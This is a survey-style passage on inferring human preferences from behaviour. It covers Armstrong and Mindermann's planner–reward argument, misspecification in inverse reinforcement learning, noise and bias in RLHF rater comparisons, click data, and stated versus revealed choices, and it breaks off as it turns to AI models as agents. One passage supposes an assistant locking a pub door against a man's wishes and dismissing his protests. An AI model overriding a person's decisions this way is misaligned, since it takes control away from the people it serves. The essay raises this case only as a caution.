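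An observer can avoid this error by claiming only what holds for every reward that fits. She can say that the man usually prefers the bypass to the village as a way to work, provided that he is choosing between routes and knows where they go. The fit can't establish either condition. A reward of −0.31 for west and −1.31 for east also perfectly fits a weathervane that points west on 73% of mornings and east on 27%. By contrast, a shopper's purchases can fail Afriat's test. A reward built from a few features can also fail to fit, so a good fit is more informative, though the reward might still describe something that has no aims.

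The behaviourising error is to stop at the policy and treat the 73% and 27% as all there is to the man's preference. An engineer who copies a policy because she only needs a copy doesn't commit this error, since she makes no claim about what the man wants. Someone who does commit it has no basis for predicting what he will do when the council moves the lane. They could assume the old percentages still hold, and in this example they would happen to be right, but they would have assumed the same if the lane now ended in a field.

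An observer can make both errors at once. Suppose she takes the logarithms of the man's choice probabilities, calls them his preferences, and says that he favours the bypass because its reward is higher. She has renamed a pattern in his behaviour and treated the name as its cause. Rewards from a better method would face the same objection if she had only compared them with the choices she fitted them to. She would have better evidence that they describe his motives if they also predicted what he did after the lane moved, and if he changed his route when he heard about the move and not before.

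## When the observed agent makes mistakes

The softmax rule allows for mistakes, but it assumes that the driver takes a worse route less often than a better one. Suppose he once got stuck behind a tractor on the lane and has overestimated the lane's delays ever since. He takes the bypass most mornings, although the lane would suit him better. An observer who uses the softmax rule will conclude that he prefers the bypass, and she won't correct her error by recording more mornings, because he makes the same mistake on most of them.

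To allow for systematic mistakes, the observer has to infer both what a person wants and how those wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever connects the two a planner. A planner *p* is a function that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π (*p*(*R*) = π). The planner contains all the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. Many pairs of a planner and a reward produce the same policy, and the observer has to decide which pair is right.

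### Every reward fits

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because one can pair any reward function with a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it is given.

Suppose a woman eats when she is hungry and waits when she is full, and an observer wants to know only which of the two acts she prefers in each situation. There are four possible answers and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each answer, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. For each answer, 64 of these planners produce the policy she actually follows. If the observer considers all 256 equally likely, whatever the woman wants, then watching her leaves the probability of each answer unchanged.

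Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any policy. For the woman, they look like this:

| Pair | How the planner picks an act | Reward: eat when hungry | Reward: wait when hungry | Reward: eat when full | Reward: wait when full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Eats when hungry and waits when full, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
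| Reversed | Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The greedy pair looks sensible in this small example, but less so when we include situations in which she makes mistakes. If she leaves her umbrella on the bus, the greedy pair assigns a reward of 1 to leaving it there. Under the reversed pair, she hates eating when hungry and hates waiting when full, and she always does what she hates most.

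Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. But if the observer knows the planner, watching her in a second environment can resolve much of the uncertainty about her preferences that remains after the first.

This ignorance matters to anyone who wants to help her. Suppose a helper must either serve a meal or clear the table, and knows only that she values one of these at 1 and the other at −1. If he always serves the meal, he may lose 2 compared with the better choice. If he tosses a coin, the expected value is 0 whichever she prefers, a loss of 1, and no other policy guarantees a smaller expected loss. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017. Whatever policy a helper follows, under some reward function it falls short of the best policy by at least half the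 largest shortfall possible for any policy under any reward function. This result bounds the loss in the worst case but doesn't establish how likely that case is.

### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists often face a similar problem. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists usually choose a simple one. An observer might likewise hope that the simplest pair is the right one.

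Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The simplest pair that fits the woman's behaviour produces her policy when its planner is run on its reward. A few more instructions turn that policy into any of the three pairs in the table, for instance by giving 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. So the shortest program for each of the three is at most a few instructions longer than the program for the simplest pair.

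How many instructions this takes depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible pair could have a program one symbol long while every other pair needed millions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if these steps never lengthen a program by more than some small constant *c*, and they count two pairs as comparably simple if the lengths of their programs differ by no more than *c*. The result follows almost immediately from these definitions, so its significance depends on whether ordinary languages are reasonable in this sense, which they probably are. Finding the act with the highest reward, for example, takes a loop and a comparison.

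But pairs that are comparably simple in this sense can still have very different probabilities. Under the usual way of favouring simplicity, each extra bit in a program halves its probability. A pair whose program is 40 bits longer than another's, about five characters of text, starts with roughly a trillionth of the other's probability. Simplicity therefore favours the three odd pairs only if they are shorter than the sensible pair, the one that matches our own judgement of what the woman wants and where she goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are shorter, but offer this only as a conjecture.

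Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. But these facts are already in the policy, which determines what each person will pay. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise that their argument works only if the sensible pair needs information that the policy doesn't contain. They argue that it does, because people disagree about what is irrational, and the same person may judge differently when the questions come in another order. This shows that picking out one pair takes further choices, but not that every sensible pair is long, since one of many may be short. Their last argument is that people have tried and failed for thousands of years to find a simple theory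 of human rationality, which they call indicative but not a proof.

The shortest program for the woman's policy might also work by representing what she wants and then finding a way to get it. In that case the program for the indifferent pair would contain the sensible pair, even though it outputs a reward of zero. An observer who read the program might find the woman's wants there, given some way to recognise them.

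The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner and a reward together fit the behaviour, they still fit when both are reversed, because the two reversals cancel out. The programs for the two pairs differ only by the few instructions that reverse the signs. One might be slightly shorter because the programming language has a shorter command for "highest" than for "lowest", but that isn't evidence of whether a mother loves or hates her children.

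Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time makes little difference. Limiting only the complexity of the reward favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the greedy pair. Even if an observer required the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, she could meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the others.

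### The same errors in mathematical form

Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss Rothbard, but the pairs in the table resemble the errors he described. The indifferent pair predicts everything the woman does while assuming she wants nothing, which is what Rothbard objected to in behaviourism. The greedy pair corresponds to Mises's claim that every action agrees perfectly with the agent's scale of values. If whatever she does earns a point on that scale, she can never act against it, and the scale can't explain why she left her umbrella on the bus.

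Psychologizing corresponds to a reward paired with an unconstrained planner. An observer can attribute any scale of preferences to the woman, even one that ranks starvation first, and explain every act that doesn't fit as a planning error. The scale then has no connection with what she does. To connect them, the observer has to limit how wants can lead to action, and can't derive that limit from her behaviour.

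Some philosophers would derive such a limit from the meaning of "preference". On Dietrich and List's functionalist view, a state is a preference only if it motivates action in the right way. Something that reliably drove the woman away from whatever it ranked highest would not be a preference, so describing her with the reversed pair misuses the term. Davidson's presumption of rationality also excludes that pair. These arguments rule out an agent who gets everything wrong, but they don't help with the case of the driver and the tractor, because the driver gets most things right and one thing wrong.

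### Modelling particular mistakes

An observer who knows which mistake to expect can include it in the model of how the agent plans. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2015 for biases such as planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future hyperbolically. They inferred people's biases and preferences together.

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses most of its value over the first few steps of delay and less over each later one. Suppose a reward of *R* is worth *R*/(1 + *t*) when it is *t* steps away. A man lives four steps from a gym with a reward of 12, and the road there passes a pub with a reward of 6 after two steps. At home, the gym is worth 12/5 = 2.4 to him and the pub 6/3 = 2, so he sets out for the gym. At the door of the pub, the pub is worth 6 and the gym 12/3 = 4, so he goes in. With a constant discount factor, his ranking could not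 have reversed on the way.

If a man sets out for the gym but repeatedly ends up in the pub, an observer who assumes a constant discount factor and random errors will conclude that he likes the pub better. One who allows for hyperbolic discounting can conclude that the gym has the higher reward for him. But even if her model fits every evening perfectly, it doesn't show that going into the pub was a mistake. Mises would say that the man's valuations changed on the way. The observer calls it a mistake because she makes the normative assumption that the preference he had when he left home should override the one he had at the pub door.

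Other mistakes come from failing to notice things. If a driver passes dangerously close to a cyclist, an ordinary IRL program may infer that he cares little about cyclists, when he may not have seen this one. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) developed a method for estimating a person's attentional biases from their actions in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They tested it on driving scenes from real roads, but the drivers were trained programs. The test shows that the method can handle complex scenes, but it is still unclear how well it works on people.

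A less specific approach is to trust some choices less than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with people comparing the outputs of AI systems. It lowers the softmax rule's β in contexts where a bias is likely, so that choices made there have less influence on the inferred reward. This works if people also compare similar outputs in better conditions. If all the comparisons came from the biased context, the option people chose more often would still get the higher inferred reward. Lowering β would even increase the inferred difference between the options, because it then takes a bigger difference in reward to explain the same percentages.

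### Learning the mistakes from data

An observer could learn which mistakes people make by watching them pursue goals she already knows. If she knows that a chess player wants to win, she can see how he goes wrong and allow for similar errors when she infers what he wants elsewhere. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning models of how people plan in this way in 2019. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also considers learning how people behave from tasks with known rewards, on the grounds that methods that use behaviour alone can't avoid strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions.

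This method still requires assumptions. The observer has to know what people want in the training tasks, and she can't have learned it from their behaviour there. She also has to assume that they make the same mistakes when pursuing other goals, but someone who thinks ten moves ahead at chess may not plan ahead for his health. And if she asks people to pursue a goal she has set, such as delivering parcels in a simulated town, some of them may be trying to finish early.

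Shah and colleagues also tried starting with a planner that is rational apart from random errors, then adjusting it to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. They didn't need to know any of the person's rewards to do this, but they had to assume that the person's real planner is close to the rational one.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that an expert may act on a reward slightly different from the true one, as when someone demonstrating a task is a little mistaken about its aim. If the difference is small, the error in the inferred reward is also bounded.

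Assuming the woman is nearly rational rules out the reversed pair, under which she does as badly as she can at every step, but not the other two. If every reward is zero, nothing she does can be a mistake, and under the greedy pair she gets the highest possible reward every time. An observer who cared only about rationality would prefer both of these to the sensible pair, under which she sometimes makes mistakes.

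So the observer also has to restrict the reward. The observer might require it to depend only on a few features, such as hunger, money and comfort, with the same weights in every situation. If a woman leaves her umbrella on a bus, the observer then can't explain it by giving that act its own reward. It costs her money and brings no comfort, so it counts as a mistake. But this restriction assumes that she wants nothing outside the list. If she left the umbrella for a stranger who was getting wet, the observer will wrongly conclude that she was careless.

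### When the model of mistakes is slightly wrong

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much a slightly wrong one distorts the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in such a model are harmless when the observer has unlimited data.

If an observer assumes that people always act optimally, any departure from that assumption can lead her to infer the wrong reward. The softmax rule tolerates a great deal of random error. If a person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, an observer who uses the rule will still infer a reward under which the right policies are best, even if the person's percentages differ from those the rule predicts. This result doesn't cover the man who usually ends up in the pub, if the gym is the better choice for him, because he takes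 the worse action more often.

To rank all policies correctly, and not just the best ones, the observer needs the agent to follow the softmax rule exactly. She can be wrong about the value of β, because that only changes the scale of the rewards. This result assumes unlimited data. In tests on small simulated grids, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the effect of a wrong β depended on the number of demonstrations as well as the size of the error.

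Errors about patience or where actions lead are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. If the observer has either the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong, she can't guarantee that the reward she infers is within 0.5 of the true one.

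A small error about someone's discount factor can lead an observer to infer rewards that produce bad advice. Suppose a man is slightly more likely to take an evening class than to skip it, and the softmax rule implies that taking it is worth 0.1 more to him. The class actually gives him a small pleasure this year and nothing afterwards. An observer who thinks his discount factor is 0.91, when it is really 0.9, could explain his choices by a reward of −90.9 this year and 100 next year, because 0.91 × 100 − 90.9 = 0.1. Under his true discount factor, those rewards make the class worth 0.9 × 100 − 90.9 = −0.9. A program that used her inferred rewards and his true discount factor would therefore advise him to skip a class he likes.

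The error is large because the cost and the benefit are both huge compared with the difference between them. An observer who knew that the class was cheap could reject this explanation. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might rule out such cases, but point out that the restricted set must still include the true reward. A restriction that leaves out something people care about can do a lot of damage. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, a program that maximises a reward based on only some of the relevant features can score arbitrarily badly on the full reward.

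Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. If a man takes the bypass on 50.1% of mornings and an observer records 49.9%, the observer will infer the opposite preference. Their measure counts this as a complete reversal because it doesn't account for the strength of a preference. The error hardly matters if the man barely cares which way he goes, but he may care a great deal and be almost unable to tell which route is quicker. His record would look the same in either case.

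These results describe what an observer can't guarantee, so they don't imply that real inferences usually go badly wrong.

### A biased person or a different world

The film viewer made fewer mistakes as she learned her own tastes, so her later choices were good evidence of them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people whose mistakes can last forever because they misperceive the results of their choices.

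Suppose a diner chooses between two restaurants. One serves a good meal on 80% of evenings and the other on 60%. He recognises only half of the good meals as good and never mistakes a bad one for a good one, so he perceives a good meal on 40% of evenings at the first and 30% at the second. Another diner judges every meal correctly, but his two restaurants serve good meals on only 40% and 30% of evenings. If both men start with the same beliefs and learn from experience in the same way, they are equally likely to make any given sequence of visits. An observer who sees only where they eat can't do better than guess which one is biased, however long she watches.

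So even if the observer knows the person's goal and his rule for learning, she can't separate the effect of his bias from the effect of what the restaurants are like. This is only because she doesn't know how good they are. If she ate at them herself, she could compare the quality of the meals with his behaviour.

Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, in which a diner discounts bad meals at a restaurant he expects to be good. Such a diner may go to the worse restaurant forever. An observer who can influence his experience could expose the bias by arranging a long run of bad meals there. An unbiased diner would lose faith in the restaurant and switch to the other one, while a biased diner who was already confident enough would keep coming back. In the main version of this test, the observer also makes the diner stay with the restaurant during the run, but another version doesn't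 require this. The test doesn't work on the man who misses half the good meals, because he and an unbiased diner both recognise every bad meal as bad. Nobody has established whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

### Normative assumptions

All these methods assume something about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative, and compare the problem to Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison fits claims about mistakes, such as that the man ought to have walked past the pub, better than claims about wants. Whether he wants to go to the gym is a fact about him, even if his behaviour doesn't settle it.

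People often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. The proof that behaviour rules out no reward applies to human observers as much as to programs, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. If a woman runs onto a platform, sees her train leaving and swears, everyone there assumes that she wanted to catch it. Her swearing is also behaviour, and in principle a planner could make people swear when they get what they want. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that people swear when they fail, not when they succeed.

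*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes another assumption, that a person's values are connected by reasons. If Miriam gets a flu jab, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and therefore that she values not having the flu. The observer can thus learn about some of her values without seeing her act on them. But Miriam may have got the jab only because her employer required it. The method also assumes that she chooses sensible means to her ends, which is in doubt when someone makes mistakes.

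Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls rather than folding. If she wants money, she may have judged from the cards that she would probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she may have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. An observer who could also look inside Alice would have more evidence.

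If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. The first seems to want money and the second seems to want Bob. But this depends on the number labelled as her chance of winning really representing that chance. With a human Alice, we would have to find out what her brain states represent. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but that would help only if we assumed that she wanted the same thing in both games.

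What an observer counts as a mistake also affects how she treats people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an assistant that serves someone's inferred reward can do better by taking decisions away from him whenever he pursues that reward badly, and that their mathematics does not represent his right to decide for himself. If the assistant infers that the man outside the pub has a stronger wish to be at the gym, it has a reason to lock the pub door, and it can attribute his protests to the same weakness that draws him to the pub.

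## Learning from people's comparisons, clicks and statements

An assistant that doesn't know whether a man would rather be at the gym or the pub could ask him. Companies that train language models do something similar when they pay people to say which of two answers is better. Social media and video companies mostly rely on what users click on and how long they watch, and someone who hands a task to an AI agent usually writes down what she wants. Answering, clicking, watching and writing instructions are all actions, so what they show about a person's preferences depends on what she was trying to do.

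### Turning comparisons into scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a paid rater sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. A developer uses many such picks to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* traces the method to the observation that people can often recognise a good answer even when nobody can write a formula for one.

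Developers usually convert picks into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))]

where *s* stands for an answer's score. This is the softmax rule for two options, with β set to 1. If raters pick A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and A's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

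The scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If raters pick a third answer, C, over A 75% of the time, C's score is 2.2 higher than B's, so the model predicts that they would pick C over B 90% of the time.

That prediction assumes that the raters are alike and that each one wavers. Suppose instead that each rater has a firm ranking, and 75% of them prefer A to B and 75% prefer C to A. The share who prefer C to B could then be anything from 50% to 100%. A developer who collects one pick for each pair of answers can't easily tell firm disagreement from wavering. But the difference matters to users, because if the disagreement is firm, a quarter of them may be getting an answer they clearly like less.

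### What the rater was choosing

Suppose a user asks for a joke about her boss. One answer is funny but cruel, and the other is mild. 75% of raters pick the mild one, so it scores 1.1 higher.

The raters may have picked the joke they would rather receive themselves. If so, the score measures how much people similar to the raters want each joke, and a company could use it to please such users.

Raters may have set their own tastes aside because the instructions told them to pick the less harmful answer. A rater could laugh at a cruel joke and still mark it down. If so, the score measures how well each joke meets the company's rule, as the raters understand it. It doesn't predict which joke they would send to a friend. The company will also need new comparisons if it changes the rule.

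Or the raters may have been in a hurry. If the mild joke was shorter, a rater paid by the task might have read only that one, found nothing wrong with it and picked it. Her choice would then reflect a preference for finishing early over reading carefully, and a language model trained on her picks might learn to write short answers.

The picks look the same in each case. To find out what the raters were doing, the company could lengthen the mild joke or rewrite the instructions and see whether the percentages change.

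*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters typically follow their instructions. It calls their ratings "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, such as how well an answer does what the user asked, and distinguishes them from what the raters would want as users. In a hypothetical example, most people say they would personally enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories. They might answer differently if asked whether a company should offer one, given the law and the interests of copyright holders.

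Raters may also interpret the same instruction differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If these raters disagree about an answer, a company may conclude that they have different values when they have only interpreted the word differently. Asking each rater again won't reveal this, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently.

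But repeating a question can expose raters who have no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same survey question months apart answered essentially at random. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that this also happens when raters judge unfamiliar or value-laden matters, though less often when one answer is clearly better. When they left out the most inconsistent raters of harmfulness, the majority's verdict reversed on 18.6% of prompts. Some verdicts may have changed because a point of view was lost. For example, if the inconsistent raters were also more tolerant of crude jokes, leaving them out would remove that tolerance as well as their errors.

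Ghafouri and colleagues want companies to keep using RLHF, but to check whether a rater gives the same answer at a later date and under a different wording before treating it as a preference. Companies are far from doing this, since *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers don't even report how often their raters agreed.

A company could also ask raters to explain their picks, but *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the explanations. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. On four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked why they chose it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person had picked an answer explaining that the name "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer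 a planet, the same person praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu takes this as evidence that raters' preferences are not stable internal states. But the swaps happened after people had made their picks, so they don't show that the picks were arbitrary. Someone who reads 40 answers on subjects she doesn't care about may have a good reason for each pick and soon forget it. The experiment does show that a rater's explanation is weak evidence of what she was choosing.

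Wu also found that the usual test of a reward model can miss bad data. Reversing a tenth of the picks at random lowered a small reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. When Wu reversed half of them, which made the data pure noise, the model tended to score longer answers higher. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers then worked no better than picking one at random, even though the top score kept rising with more candidates.

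### Clicks and viewing time

A user who clicks on a headline prefers opening the article to scrolling past it, given what she expects from the headline. Her click doesn't show whether she was glad to have read the article. Viewing time is just as ambiguous, since someone who plays a video to the end may have been interested, waiting for a useful part or not watching at all.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that designers should infer users' mental states as well as predict their behaviour. They compare this to sonar, where a submarine's crew needs physics to convert the time sound takes to return into a distance. Designers likewise need psychology to infer what users want from their clicks. More data would improve predictions of clicks but would not supply that psychology. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm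 design*, also argue that the problem is not technological, because modern algorithms already predict accurately.

Their best evidence comes from an audit of Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. The audit found that in the United States, Feed ranked posts by a white user's black friends lower than posts by white friends, and did the reverse for black users. A second audit found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how interested users were in the posts, and users said they valued posts from both groups about equally.

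Kleinberg and colleagues argue that because people scroll through posts quickly and automatically, a program trained on their clicks picks up biases that those people wouldn't endorse on reflection. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, didn't show the same pattern.

The users might have told the researchers what sounded respectable. The friend suggestions reflect what people did rather than what they said, but accepting a friend is a different choice from reading a post. Someone could welcome friends from every group and still enjoy some friends' posts more. A laboratory experiment gives stronger support, because time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

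Even if haste causes the bias, the slower choice may not be the true preference. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and say that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. That definition is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. It is reasonable when the bias is racial, but less so when someone enjoys silly videos and feels, on reflection, that she ought to prefer documentaries.

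Mental states are harder to check than behaviour. A company can check whether a user clicked on a post as predicted, but it can't tell from any number of clicks whether she really wanted to. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that a designer who measures only behaviour cannot judge whether an algorithm serves the mental state he cares about. They recommend surveying a small sample of users, learning how their answers relate to their behaviour, and applying the result to similar users and posts. A designer can also compare quick actions, such as clicking, with slower ones, such as reading to the end or writing a comment. If people often click on a type of post but rarely finish reading it, their clicks are probably a poor guide to what they want.

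But slower actions may be biased too. To estimate what someone would choose without haste, the designer needs a mathematical model of how haste affects choices, and psychologists seldom provide one. The calculations can also be too hard. As *MindZero* (2026) explains, there may be infinitely many possibilities for a user's beliefs and goals, and a program that infers them has to work out what the user would do under each possibility it considers.

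Kleinberg and colleagues reply that an imperfect inference can still be useful. People tend to click on search results near the top even when a lower result is better. Researchers measured this tendency by tracking people's eye movements, and engineers used the findings to improve the rankings. The example is convincing partly because an engineer can test for the tendency by moving a result up or down the page. It also doesn't depend on whether a user's quick or considered choices matter more, because hardly anyone wants a worse result just because it is at the top.

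In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) propose using algorithms as "thought partners" that help people reflect on their choices. They note that simply respecting revealed preferences does little about people's mistakes, and that nudging everyone towards the same behaviour neglects differences in what they want.

### What people say they want

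Surveys can help to interpret clicks only if people's answers are informative, and Rothbard thought they weren't. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, he called it absurd to look for consumers' preference scales by asking them which of two bundles of goods they would prefer. The method assumes that their preferences will stay the same. They also face no actual choice, value things differently when they talk about them than when they choose, and may not be telling the truth.

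Paul Kecskemeti thought questionnaires were better than observation because he distinguished ethical valuations from utility. Rothbard answered that ethical valuations are judgements of utility, or a subset of them. Even if Rothbard was right, some preferences are hard to show through action. A person can't buy the rules she thinks an AI company should follow, so a company that wants to know her view has to ask her.

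Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared statements with choices in an experiment that meets some of Rothbard's objections. American adults made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them. One agent, based on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, received a person's choices, and another received only the instructions. Each person later chose one lottery from each of 13 new pairs, and the researchers counted how often each agent had predicted those choices. After excluding people who wrote useless instructions or pasted text in, the researchers had 267 participants.

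| Information the agent received | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |

Rothbard's objection that people who answer questions face no actual choice mostly doesn't apply here, because either agent's decisions could determine a person's bonus. For the same reason, people had little to gain by lying. The experiment took 27 minutes on average, so their tastes probably didn't change much either. His remaining objection is that people value things differently when they talk about them. The three-point gap is consistent with this, but the instructions were still useful, raising accuracy from 65% to 71%.

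Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. In their example, a traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight and gets a very long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own, and did about as well as the choices themselves. Words could therefore convey most of what the choices showed, although Claude had to see the choices to find those words. Two well-chosen examples were enough to match the written instructions, as long as they were difficult choices rather than ones where nearly everybody would pick the same lottery.

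The agent with the choices did better for 46% of people, the agent with the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People had to decide which agent would act for them. Excluding ties, only 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, which is not significantly different from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their errors came mainly from wrong expectations about how well each agent would do.

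All these percentages use a person's later choices as the correct answers. Suppose someone takes $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40, but takes a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both chances by four, so someone who maximises expected utility would switch only if indifferent between the options. The advantage of choices over instructions was about six percentage points larger for people who showed four patterns of this type than for people who showed none.

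Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. These people may also have made mistakes that their instructions told the agent to avoid. If a woman writes "always take the higher average payment" and then takes the sure $30, an agent that follows her rule gets a lower score, even though she might prefer its choice to her own. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it is harder to evaluate an agent when people's statements and choices differ.

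When a user's instructions and her behaviour led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The user's choice of model therefore affects whether an agent gives more weight to what she wrote or to what she did.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI developers should stop treating preferences as the target. They oppose what they call the "preferentist" view, which holds that people's preferences adequately represent their values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that AI systems should act on the preferences of one or more people. This view is common in practice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most relied heavily on preferences without defining values.

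One objection is that a preference shows how someone ranks two options but not why. Two people may both prefer beans to beef, one for her health and the other to spare cattle. A developer who knows only their rankings can't predict which of them would eat lab-grown beef. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences can be incomplete. Someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may neither prefer one option nor consider them equally good. Scores can't represent an incomplete preference, because they always rank two options or tie them.

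Preferences also change, and an AI system can change them. A video service could satisfy more of its users' preferences by finding videos they like, or by getting them to like the videos it already has. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They think a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants. It helps him understand a hard choice without making it for him, avoids manipulating him and may refuse to harm others on his behalf. An assistant that followed these norms wouldn't lock the pub door, even if it had correctly inferred that the man would rather be at the gym. Raters' picks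 would be evidence of what good assistance is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works this way, even if its developers describe it differently. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects the idea that alignment means matching preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede to defenders of preferences that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. They also accept that a general assistant must learn each user's preferences. Even a well-behaved assistant could book the wrong flight if it doesn't know how much its user hates layovers.

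Norms don't avoid the difficulties of interpreting what people say and do either. Developers would have to find out which norms people accept, and "a good assistant" is at least as open to interpretation as "helpful". People who negotiate the norms will presumably argue for the ones they prefer. If a preference is any comparative ranking, it can rest on moral reasons, as it might when someone prefers an assistant that never manipulates her to one that sometimes does. Several of the objections apply only to narrower kinds of preference, such as preferences about a person's own benefit or those she happens to have at the moment.

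Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that a norm against manipulation doesn't depend on whether anyone prefers it. It should still protect a user whom an assistant has persuaded to enjoy being manipulated. This is a good reason not to judge the assistant's behaviour only by her current preferences. But to notice that it had changed her preferences, the assistant would need evidence of what they were before.

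## AI systems as the agents observed

An AI system that has to find out what its user prefers also makes choices itself. When a language model is offered two tasks and asked which it would rather do, it nearly always names one. To produce the answer, it scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, and samples a token from them. So when a model answers "A", an observer learns that "A" was a probable continuation of that prompt. The model may have a lasting tendency to pick the task listed under A, or it may tend to write "A" after prompts of this kind whatever the task is.

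She can begin to separate these by swapping the tasks and rewording the question. If the model still picks the same task, she has found a disposition. Guala may count that as a preference, and Dennett would if it helped her predict the model's behaviour reliably, but Rothbard would still require a motive.

### Models that had to do the tasks they picked

Most earlier studies only asked models what they would prefer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models from ten providers to act on their choices. In each trial, a model saw two tasks, wrote A or B on the first line of its answer, and then did the task it had chosen.

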